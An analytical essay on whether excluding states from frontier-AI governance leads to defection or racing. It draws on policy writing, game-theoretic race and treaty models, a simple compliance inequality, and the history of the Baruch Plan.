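# Exclusion from AI governance as a cause of defection and racing

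## The argument and what it would have to show

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, but the systems' effects, from new medicines to automated cyberattacks, cross borders. Governments have therefore begun to discuss common rules on which tests a model must pass before release, who may buy the chips that train it, how fast developers may extend its abilities, and who checks compliance. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asked how much influence other countries would keep if the United States and China set the pace of development between them.

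Some people who worry about AI safety want only a few governments to make the decisions. They argue that dangerous systems may arrive quickly, and that every extra government can delay a decision, veto it or leak related secrets. A few states control the chips and host the companies, so their agreement would cover most of the danger. Critics reply that excluding the other states is dangerous too. An excluded state is one that is expected to follow the rules, or must live with their results, but has no decision rights, meaning a vote, a veto or another formal role in making the rules. Such a state may refuse the rules, start a rival programme or obstruct inspectors. If so, keeping the group small speeds up decisions now but leads to defection and racing later.

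### Why governments prefer small forums

Shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, Adan set out both sides of the argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. The term "Global South" usually refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Much of the early discussion of AI governance took place in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The last two had only a few members from the Global South, such as Mexico and Turkey.

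Adan finds three arguments behind this preference. First, small groups of similar states reach consensus faster, while larger groups can prolong or derail already difficult talks. Second, the risk comes mostly from the few countries that host leading AI companies, all in the Global North except China, so their agreement alone might remove much of it. Third, rules that begin in a small group can spread. Other countries copied or drew on the EU's data-protection regulation, and more than 130 countries joined the OECD's plan for a global minimum tax, which began in talks within the OECD and G20.

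Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reach a similar view on geopolitical grounds. They argue that because the leading powers treat AI as a matter of national security, like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply, while wider bodies must work from narrower common ground. They recommend starting with a core group and working outward. Limits on military AI, for instance, have to begin with the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible without them. Their argument is mostly about the order in which cooperation should develop. They also want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write technical standards, partly to make the standards more legitimate, which concedes part of the critics' case.

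Another argument for exclusion is that it could give the leading country time to make its AI systems safe. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasoned that a country two years ahead of its rivals could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety, but that without a lead it would face a race. He thought export controls, which deny technology to rivals, were the most likely way to create the lead, though he allowed that the attempt might be futile. In this argument exclusion is a means to safety, and more than a side effect of wanting quicker negotiations.

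Anthropic said that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced labs "at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). On this view, the group must include at least those labs, and it must grow whenever another country gets near the frontier.

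### Adan's reasons for early inclusion

Adan's case for including the Global South starts from this last point. As AI development gets cheaper, technical knowledge spreads and key resources become free online, many countries will probably gain capabilities that only a few have now. For some dangers, one country's failure is enough to expose the whole world. For example, a country might fail to stop the publication of a biological design tool that helps people build weapons, and such tools need comparatively little computing power. She concludes that most exclusive regimes will probably fail unless they eventually admit more countries.

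*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or a hundredfold every four. So even if a latecomer never catches the leaders, who keep advancing, it may within a few years reach a level that caused alarm when they reached it.

Adan gives two reasons for the separate claim that leaving countries out today forfeits their cooperation later. First, she describes early inclusion as a kind of diplomatic capital, because countries that take part and feel valued at the start are more likely to stay committed, and their presence keeps the first drafts from locking in features that would put others off later. A poor country may think, for example, that a framework built around the dangers of proliferation would slow its growth. Second, she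 expects competitors to try to win over the countries left out. China had been courting the Global South through its Belt and Road investments, and had announced an AI study group within BRICS, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

Her precedents are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, two projects of major economies that, she writes, "seemingly faltered" because exclusion bred mistrust among the countries left out. She is right to hedge, because although mistrust among outsiders may have contributed, the decisive opposition came from insiders. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting treaty in 2012, even though the EU had helped negotiate it.

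Her other practical reason is expertise. Countries of the Global South have policy and technical knowledge, gather and label much of the data, and have met problems that rich countries seldom see. A small group would lose this expertise even if every excluded state obeyed.

There is also an ethical reason for inclusion. Misinformation, bias, lost jobs and unsafe products affect people everywhere, so the countries affected ought to have a say in the rules. That would be true even if no excluded state ever broke a rule, and evidence that excluded states do break rules would not show that anyone had wronged them. How much legitimacy increases cooperation matters only to the predictions. Advocates often mix the ethical reason with the predictions. Encode Justice (2025), in a report on the Global South and AI safety summits, listed six reasons for inclusion that begin with regulatory arbitrage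 (moving an activity to wherever the rules are loosest) and end with ethical responsibility.

Adan wants Global South countries included in "a substantial portion of early conversations", which is less than a vote, and she accepts that there is a place for tight-knit talks among great powers. She predicts that countries will commit if they are included and feel valued, but leaves open whether that would be enough without any formal power. A later paper she co-wrote, excerpted in The Living Library's *Voice and Access in AI*, treats lack of access to AI and lack of participation in governing it as separate problems.

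### Ryan and Amodei on a coalition of democracies

The dispute became concrete in June 2026, when Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a global coalition around AI. Its members would coordinate safety rules, share economic benefits, defend one another and lock down the supply chain for advanced chips.

Amodei wants the coalition to draw in the rest of the world by making membership "more and more attractive" and staying out less and less attractive. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first, followed by less aligned countries that are prepared to meet the coalition's standards in exchange for the benefits. Ideally the entire world would join. Failing that, he expects the coalition to give democracies the best chance to "contain and outcompete" governments that will not give up repression.

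The essay is less clear about states that are neither allies nor enemies. Amodei would deny the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, but a few lines later he would deny chips to "adversaries". A neutral developing country is outside the coalition but is not an adversary, so its access would depend on which he meant. He stipulates that each nation keeps full authority over its own affairs, but he describes no procedure by which later entrants could help write the standards they must meet. In domestic politics he insists on checks and balances for both governments and AI companies, because he doubts that either can safely be entrusted with such power, but he proposes no comparable check that non-members could apply to the coalition.

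Ryan (2026) replied to Amodei on 13 June in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute. He welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but criticised the international half of the plan. He argues that the rules must reach beyond the coalition because an engineered pathogen or an AI system out of control would not stop at its borders. He thinks a regime that leaves out much of the world will struggle with verification (checking by inspection, monitoring or shared records that the parties keep an agreement), because inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including those where political trust is lacking. It will also struggle with legitimacy, because those expected to comply should have some part in shaping the rules. He notes that Amodei's proposal mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits, although its weak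 health systems and poorly defended infrastructure make it one of the most exposed parts of the world. He would begin with a UN General Assembly process on verification, give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards, borrow from arms control, and give the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any one coalition.

Ryan is right that universal membership is only an aspiration in Amodei's plan, but "closed group" goes too far, because any state that meets the terms can join. Their real disagreement is over who writes the rules, since a country can join without having helped write them. Amodei expects governments to join to get chips and models. His plan works as long as outsiders can't get these elsewhere, so Adan's worry about competing coalitions bears directly on it. Ryan relies on consent instead. He claims that an imposed system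 is "unlikely to command the cooperation" it needs, but gives no example of excluded states withholding cooperation.

His historical examples partly undercut his argument. He presents the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as an institution built for rivals as well as friends, but it gave its members unequal rights. The New Indian Express' *Kicking down the AI ladder*, an opinion piece against Amodei's coalition, describes the treaty as entrenching the existing nuclear powers. He also recalls the attempt to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the text after a decade of work. The United States had a full share in that negotiation, so decision rights do not guarantee cooperation.

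Amodei has since given a larger place in his plans to at least one outsider, China, which is the one able to build frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, proposes that democracies coordinate with each other and then, so far as possible, with authoritarian governments. He thinks that widening the American lead over three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits with China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) described the global step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

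### Exclusion, legitimacy and defection

Exclusion has degrees, and influence is easy to mistake for a right to decide. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign governments had no vote on either decision, but they could make their case. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* reports that President Macron of France argued at the June G7 summit that nobody would pay for American models that might be shut off at any moment. A government in that position may well get what it wants, but it is still excluded because it has no right to decide.

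Legitimacy here means that those subject to a rule believe, with or without justification, that its makers had the right to make it. Ryan ties legitimacy to taking part in making the rule, but governments may also accept a rule as legitimate because they trust its makers' competence or like its results.

An excluded state can defect in three ways, by refusing the rules, building a rival programme, or obstructing verification. Less directly, it can withhold help, breaking no rule itself but declining to help enforce the rules on others. For example, its customs officers might let diverted chips through, or its diplomats might abstain when others propose sanctions. This takes little effort and no data centres, so a mild grievance might be enough to cause it. It is also hard to recognise, because an underfunded customs service would let the same shipments through.

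### Five links that evidence can test

For any one state, the claim that exclusion causes defection or withheld help is true only if all of these hold:

1. The state feels excluded.
2. It resents the exclusion.
3. The resentment changes its policy beyond what security and profit already dictate.
4. It has the capacity to act on the changed policy.
5. Decision rights would have changed the outcome.

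If each link in the chain held with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But the chain may need to hold for only one excluded state, as with Adan's single careless country. Suppose it had just a 5 per cent chance of holding for each of thirty excluded states, independently of one another. The chance that it held for at least one would be about 79 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real evidence. A statistical study that finds a small average effect of exclusion is reassuring about a rule that can tolerate a few holdouts, but much less so about a rule that one holdout can ruin.

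The UN has counted the states outside the main AI governance initiatives, but it is harder to establish whether those states feel excluded. A government may trust an ally or a regional body to speak for it, or have more urgent priorities. Kerry and colleagues observe that many people in poorer countries see AI governance as part of a wider agenda of AI for development, and The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) describes developing countries' hopes of skipping entire stages of technology. Such governments may care more about lacking computing power than about lacking a vote. Speeches and UN votes are evidence of whether a government feels excluded, but spending money or trading favours to get a seat is stronger evidence.

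A state can also know that it had no vote and not care, which is most countries' attitude to most technical standards. Public complaints are weak evidence that a government cares, because one that wants cheaper chips has reason to talk about injustice whether or not it feels wronged. Internal records are better evidence where historians have them. Laboratory experiments can show whether people comply less with rules they had no say in, but their subjects are individuals, and foreign ministries may behave differently.

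The third link is the hardest to test, because excluded states usually have other reasons to do what an aggrieved state would do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint frontier programme for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China. Although this looks like a rival programme born of exclusion, its stated motive is strategic dependence in a world where the United States controls about 75 per cent of AI computing power, and a vote on safety rules would not reduce that dependence. Resentment need not lead to defection either. The New Indian Express piece is as indignant as anything in this debate, but it advises India to make itself indispensable to the global AI supply chain rather than pursue full autonomy. Formal models provide a baseline by showing what a state that cared only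 about its own gains would do. Statistical studies can then compare states that face similar threats but have different standing in a regime.

Even if the argument's other conditions hold, an excluded state may lack the capacity to defect or race. By the Oxford initiative's figures, American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, and few governments could afford even a fraction of that. Excluding a state without this capacity may be unjust without being dangerous. The states most able to defect are also those the powerful are most likely to invite. The argument therefore applies most to countries that are strong enough to do damage but weak enough to be left out, and to acts that need little capacity, such as withholding help. Relevant evidence includes counts of chips, data centres and researchers, and draft treaties that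 try to anticipate non-members.

Even if a state feels excluded, resents it, changes course and has the means to defect or race, it might have done the same with a vote. Or something other than a vote might have kept it cooperating. Ho and colleagues list incentives to participate as a key challenge for any standard-setting body and suggest, more speculatively, that shared development of frontier AI or access to it could provide those incentives. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University, go further and see inclusive governance as "capability provision" rather than seats in decision-making bodies. On their view, a developing country is included when it can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power. To separate the effects of votes from those of benefits, a researcher needs cases where states received one without the other, or experiments that vary them independently.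 In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed something close to such a case, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. If the partners gain no vote over the rules and still help to enforce them, the case for decision rights will be weaker, at least among allies.

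## What formal models predict about states outside an agreement

Formal models leave out pride and grievance. Each player has a few options, values each possible outcome, and picks the option that gives it the best outcome given what the others do. The result is a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a model can't show whether a state resents exclusion, but it provides a baseline for judging how much of the state's behaviour needs to be explained by resentment.

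### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, and later models of AI competition build on it. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

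A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread over μ points, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the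 loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), where the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they never start cutting, so s stays at 1 and the risk is zero. A race with more teams is more dangerous because each team is less likely to have won anyway, and so expects to lose less by cutting safety.

If every team knows every capability, only the two most capable teams matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ exceeds e.

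Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restated this full-information case to build on it. Their formulas for the leader's safety and the average risk match the originals. The average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, with (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) added when μ is larger. Working through the integral gives the same result. They did not restate the other two cases, in which teams know nothing or know only their own capability.

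### What an extra team does

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here extra teams and extra information both increase the danger. But extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

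In the table, n counts the teams that build AI, not the governments that vote on the rules, so the table doesn't by itself support keeping states out. Giving a vote to a state with no AI programme leaves n unchanged, but n rises if an excluded state responds by starting a programme. Critics of exclusion in effect predict that it will raise n, while supporters of export controls expect that denying chips will keep n down. The race model gives both sides a reason to care about n, but it doesn't cover what makes a state enter the race.

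When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams. Adding a third developer to a race between two would therefore leave the risk unchanged if enmity also fell by a third, say from 0.6 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology, or merging teams into joint projects, and they consider merging the best way to reduce the number of teams. A vote might help build trust, but states can share technology without one.

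The model probably exaggerates the danger from a typical excluded state. It assumes that every team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as anyone else, and that entering takes no resources. Most excluded states are far behind in computing power and talent, and many would not spend resources to enter a race they expected to lose. Even if one did enter, a third-ranked team would not affect the leader's safety when all capabilities are known, because that depends only on the leader's distance from the runner-up. By this reasoning, the excluded states to worry about are those that might come close to the top two.

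Bova and colleagues also show how shared benefits could slow a race even if no one gains a vote. Under a windfall clause, competitors promise to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. In their main example, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, firms do better by pledging the whole prize than by pledging nothing, provided they regard the donations as at most about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. They note that firms' view of the donations would depend on how the recipients are chosen, and might differ if all competitors had an equal say. So decision rights can matter even in a scheme that shares only benefits.

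### Five teams instead of two

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating. A population of 100 players competes in races of many rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Some players always follow safety rules, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy what their rivals did in the previous round. In the main example, unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

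When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. With two teams, everyone does better under universal safety when the probability of disaster is above 0.33, but safe conduct spreads through the population only when it is above 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, players come to act unsafely, which leaves all of them worse off.

In their supporting material, Han and colleagues extend the model to N teams. The lower threshold remains 1 − 1/a, where a is the speed advantage of unsafe players, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × a), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. With five teams and the same speed advantage, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, so unsafe conduct wins in far more cases where universal safety would be better. A larger group is more likely to include at least one member that cuts corners, and that member wins. This is close to Adan's worry that one country's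 failure may expose everyone.

Players who copy their rivals don't help in a short race. Retaliation comes too late, so the thresholds are the same for them as for players who are always safe. In a long race, the probability of catching violators matters much more, and an outsider's ability to obstruct inspection would too. But Han and colleagues assume that all players have the same abilities, and none of the players is a government that is affected by the race without competing in it.

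### Two superpowers and no third state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, deals directly with agreements. It examines whether two superpowers might each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work. In the model, each can pause, or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The value of winning is set at 1 and, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the cost of a catastrophe can exceed it.

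In the paper's case where the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, two equal powers would each match the other's pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 1.6 times the value of winning. As one pulls ahead, it becomes willing to match a pause almost regardless of how harmful a catastrophe would be, while the laggard's threshold rises towards 4.2. When the harm falls between the two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, a situation the paper calls "Subversion". A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier.

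The laggard in this model is the other superpower, which must agree to the pause, so it does not represent an excluded state. Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by the concentration of computing power and talent. They leave larger games to future work, but expect from the results of Armstrong and colleagues that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Their paper therefore does not address whether a third state would undermine a pause agreed without it, or whether consulting that state would matter.

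Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, also analyse stability with two players. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. Defecting is worth the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the defector's chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state would need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning for defection to be worth more than cooperation. For a state with a 5 per cent chance, defection would be worth only about 0.07, so by this reckoning most outsiders would do better to cooperate than to race. The model does not cover smaller offences that remain open to them, such as obstructing an inspection.

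Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which a few "approvers" must sign each update of the rules that the chips enforce. More approvers give better protection against abuse, but agreement takes longer, and the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. If only powerful states are approvers, though, it may be hard to persuade smaller ones to join and cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one collective approver, which would give those states a share in a veto without adding dozens of vetoes. This compromise is plausible, but their discussion is informal and does not model how much cooperation it would produce.

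### Why states join treaties, and why they stay out

No court can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, so the economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties would hold without one. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation.

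A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 20 identical countries can each take a precaution that costs 1 and gives every country a benefit of 0.3. No country would do this alone, but four would do it together, because each would get 1.2 and so gain 0.2 after the cost. If one of the four left, the other three would get only 0.9 each and stop, so the country that left would lose its gain. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 1.2 by staying out and would get only 0.5 after the cost by joining. The treaty therefore stays at four members, although each country would gain 5 if all 20 acted together. If the benefit were only 0.06, the stable treaty would have 17 members, but even universal membership would gain each country just 0.2.

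The 16 outsiders stay out because they benefit from the members' efforts anyway, not because they are aggrieved, and they would do the same if they had helped write the treaty. An agreement among the leading AI powers to slow down could put other states in this position, since they would face lower risks and have time to catch up without restraining themselves. Their free-riding could then be mistaken for a response to exclusion.

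One way to stop free-riding is to make the agreement conditional on membership. The windfall clause of Bova and colleagues binds nobody until every competitor has signed, so nobody can enjoy the others' restraint from outside. In the example, a treaty that needed all 20 signatures would give each country 5 if all signed and nothing if any refused. But the threat to abandon the treaty may not be believable, because if one country refused, the other 19 could still gain 4.7 each by going ahead, and the one that refused would get 5.7. If the others did carry out the threat, any one country could block the agreement, and supporters of small groups want to avoid giving countries that power.

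Barrett later pointed out, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), that some global problems instead depend on the weakest link. Smallpox eradication did, because the disease could return from any country that failed to eliminate it. In such cases a state usually wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs, and efforts commonly fail because a poor or badly governed country cannot. If the release of dangerous biological design tools is a weakest-link problem, a government that is willing but unable to prevent it would be helped more by money and technical assistance than by a vote.

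### Gruber's objection

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber provides the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that exclusion breeds defection. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he asked why governments join international institutions that they would rather had never existed. His answer is that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up an institution without the others. Once they do, the outsiders can no longer keep the previous status quo and must choose between joining and staying out. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that every state that joins expects to gain.

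Lloyd Gruber's main cases were the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement. On his account, Mexico's government would have preferred the situation before the United States and Canada made their own trade agreement in 1988. Once they had, Mexico risked losing trade and investment by staying outside, so it sought to join. Similarly, a state might value the world before a coalition at 10, membership at 6 and exclusion at 4. It would join because membership is better than exclusion, although it would be worse off than before, had no part in designing the institution and might bitterly resent this.

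This goes against the claim that resentment changes what states do. Amodei's coalition of democracies relies on the same mechanism. If it worked, governments' acceptance of the terms would not be evidence that they thought the rules were legitimate.

Gruber and Barrett disagree about outsiders because they study agreements with different effects. Outsiders in Barrett's game are better off than they would be without a treaty, while those in Gruber's cases are worse off. An AI coalition might have both effects, since its restraint on dangerous development would benefit everyone while its control of chips would hurt those outside. The balance would vary from state to state. A country that needs foreign chips would probably have to join, but one that mainly fears being left behind might welcome a pause by the leaders and stay out.

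Gruber's argument also has limits. It requires that the founders can do without the outsiders, which is less plausible when they need dozens of countries to admit inspectors than when they are setting tariffs among themselves. A rival coalition of the kind Adan worries about would make it easier to stay out of the first one. Gruber also mainly explains why states join. A government that signed because it had no choice may still do as little as possible afterwards, and go-it-alone power does little to make its customs officers enforce the agreement diligently.

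### When compliance means little

Treaty records are also hard to use as evidence of whether exclusion matters, because states choose which treaties to make. If states mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high but will prove little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, made this argument in reply to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In the early 1990s, Chayes and Chayes had argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that most breaches come from ambiguous texts or lack of capacity, which seemed to imply that enforcement was less important than help and persuasion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed measuring a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger gains but also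 a larger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

If excluded states obey a rule that doesn't require them to give up anything they want, their obedience doesn't show that exclusion is harmless. The obedience of states with a full vote doesn't show that voting produces cooperation either, because they may have used their votes to keep the rule undemanding. The informative cases, in which a state gave up something it wanted, are harder to find.

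AI may need agreements that demand more of states than past ones have. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. If they are right, good compliance with past treaties is weak evidence of how states would treat limits on frontier AI, whether or not they had a vote on those limits.

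### How much legitimacy has to add

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. It comes from none of the works above, and its numbers are invented. A state complies with a rule if

b + pS + L ≥ v

Here b is the benefit of membership, p is the chance that a violation is detected, and S is the sanction that follows. L is how much the state will sacrifice because it regards the rule as legitimate. The outside option, v, is what the state expects to gain by breaking the rule or staying out.

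If b = 2, p = 0.5 and S = 10, benefits and expected sanctions add up to 7. If the outside option is worth 10, legitimacy must supply at least 3 for the state to comply. If it is worth 30, as it might be for a state that believes AI will decide its survival, legitimacy must supply at least 23, and it is hard to imagine a voting procedure providing that much. If the outside option is worth only 4, the state complies without any belief in legitimacy. Gruber's outsiders are in this last position because the coalition has reduced the value of staying out.

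If other governments withhold help, reducing the chance of detection to 0.3, expected sanctions drop from 5 to 3, and the state whose outside option is worth 10 needs a legitimacy of 5 instead of 3. If those governments also keep trading with violators, reducing the sanction from 10 to 6, the required legitimacy rises to 6.2.

| Outside option (v) | Legitimacy needed with full help | With detection at 0.3 | With detection at 0.3 and sanction at 6 |
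|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 23 | 25 | 26.2 |

Legitimacy therefore makes a direct difference only to states near the margin. A state with a very valuable outside option will defect even if it thinks the rule is fair, and one with a poor outside option will comply even if it thinks the rule is outrageous. But legitimacy also acts indirectly through p and S, where other states' beliefs matter. For example, a government with an outside option of 10 that gives legitimacy a weight of 4 complies when detection is at 0.5 but defects when it falls to 0.3, even though its own opinion of the rule hasn't changed. If it also stops helping, detection may fall further and lead another state to defect.

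Most decisions about helping are close to the margin, because helping costs a government little, perhaps the salaries of a few more customs inspectors, and hardly anyone punishes it for not helping. If the cost is 1 and there is no reward or penalty, a legitimacy of 1 is enough to decide whether the government helps. The same government might need a legitimacy of 20 to give up its own AI programme. So if exclusion does cause trouble, withheld help is the first place to look for it on these numbers. However, money might solve the problem just as well, because a coalition could remove the cost by paying for the inspectors.

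Besides removing legitimacy, exclusion may humiliate a state, which might then want the rule to fail. L would then be negative. With an outside option of 4 and detection at 0.5, complying beats defecting by 3, so only a strong grievance would make the state defect. With detection at 0.3, the margin falls to 1, and a milder grievance would be enough.

Legitimacy (L) is hard to observe, so the inequality is easy to misuse. Whenever a state complies although benefits and sanctions seem too small to explain it, someone can credit legitimacy, and only evidence that measured legitimacy independently could refute the claim. The terms also affect one another. A government may want a vote because it expects the vote to help it win better benefits, in which case the vote raises b and may not affect L.

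Giving newcomers a vote can also weaken a rule. Suppose that admitting a state to the decision raises its L from 0 to 3, but that it and the other newcomers vote to reduce the sanction from 10 to 4. Expected sanctions fall from 5 to 2, so the total stays at 7. The state with an outside option of 10 still defects, and every state that was not admitted now faces a weaker sanction. Supporters of small groups fear this kind of result, but its likelihood depends on what the newcomers want. If they fear AI accidents more than the founders do, as some of the most exposed countries may, they might vote for a stronger sanction.

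## The nuclear order and the grievances of states without the bomb

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how states behave under rules they consider unequal. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and binds every other member to go without the bomb, and many of those members have complained about this for more than fifty years. If exclusion regularly led to defection, nuclear history should contain many examples. It is hard to tell whether the complaints changed what governments did, because most of the governments that complained loudest also had a dangerous neighbour or a nuclear industry to protect.

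### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and send out its own inspectors. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Baruch had reworked the earlier American Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

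Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite sequence, in which a convention would ban the bomb at once and controls would follow. The order mattered because only the United States had any bombs. Baruch's sequence would have preserved the American monopoly until the controls were complete, while Gromyko's would have ended it before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

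The Soviet government publicly objected to the inequality. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Gromyko called the proposals "one-sided" at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) and said the monopoly was an illusion because no country could hold one indefinitely.

Soviet archives suggest that Soviet policy did not depend on this complaint. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, the historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. During 1946 the Soviet Union mostly changed its argument. In July Gromyko told a private committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic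 Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that seeming to oppose all verification weakened the Soviet position, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, whether or not he believed agreement was possible. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

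The Soviet Union also had decision rights throughout, with a seat on the commission and a veto in the Security Council. The commission adopted its report by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then failed in the Security Council. The episode shows how a strong state reacts when asked to surrender a veto, so it is weak evidence about states that never had one.

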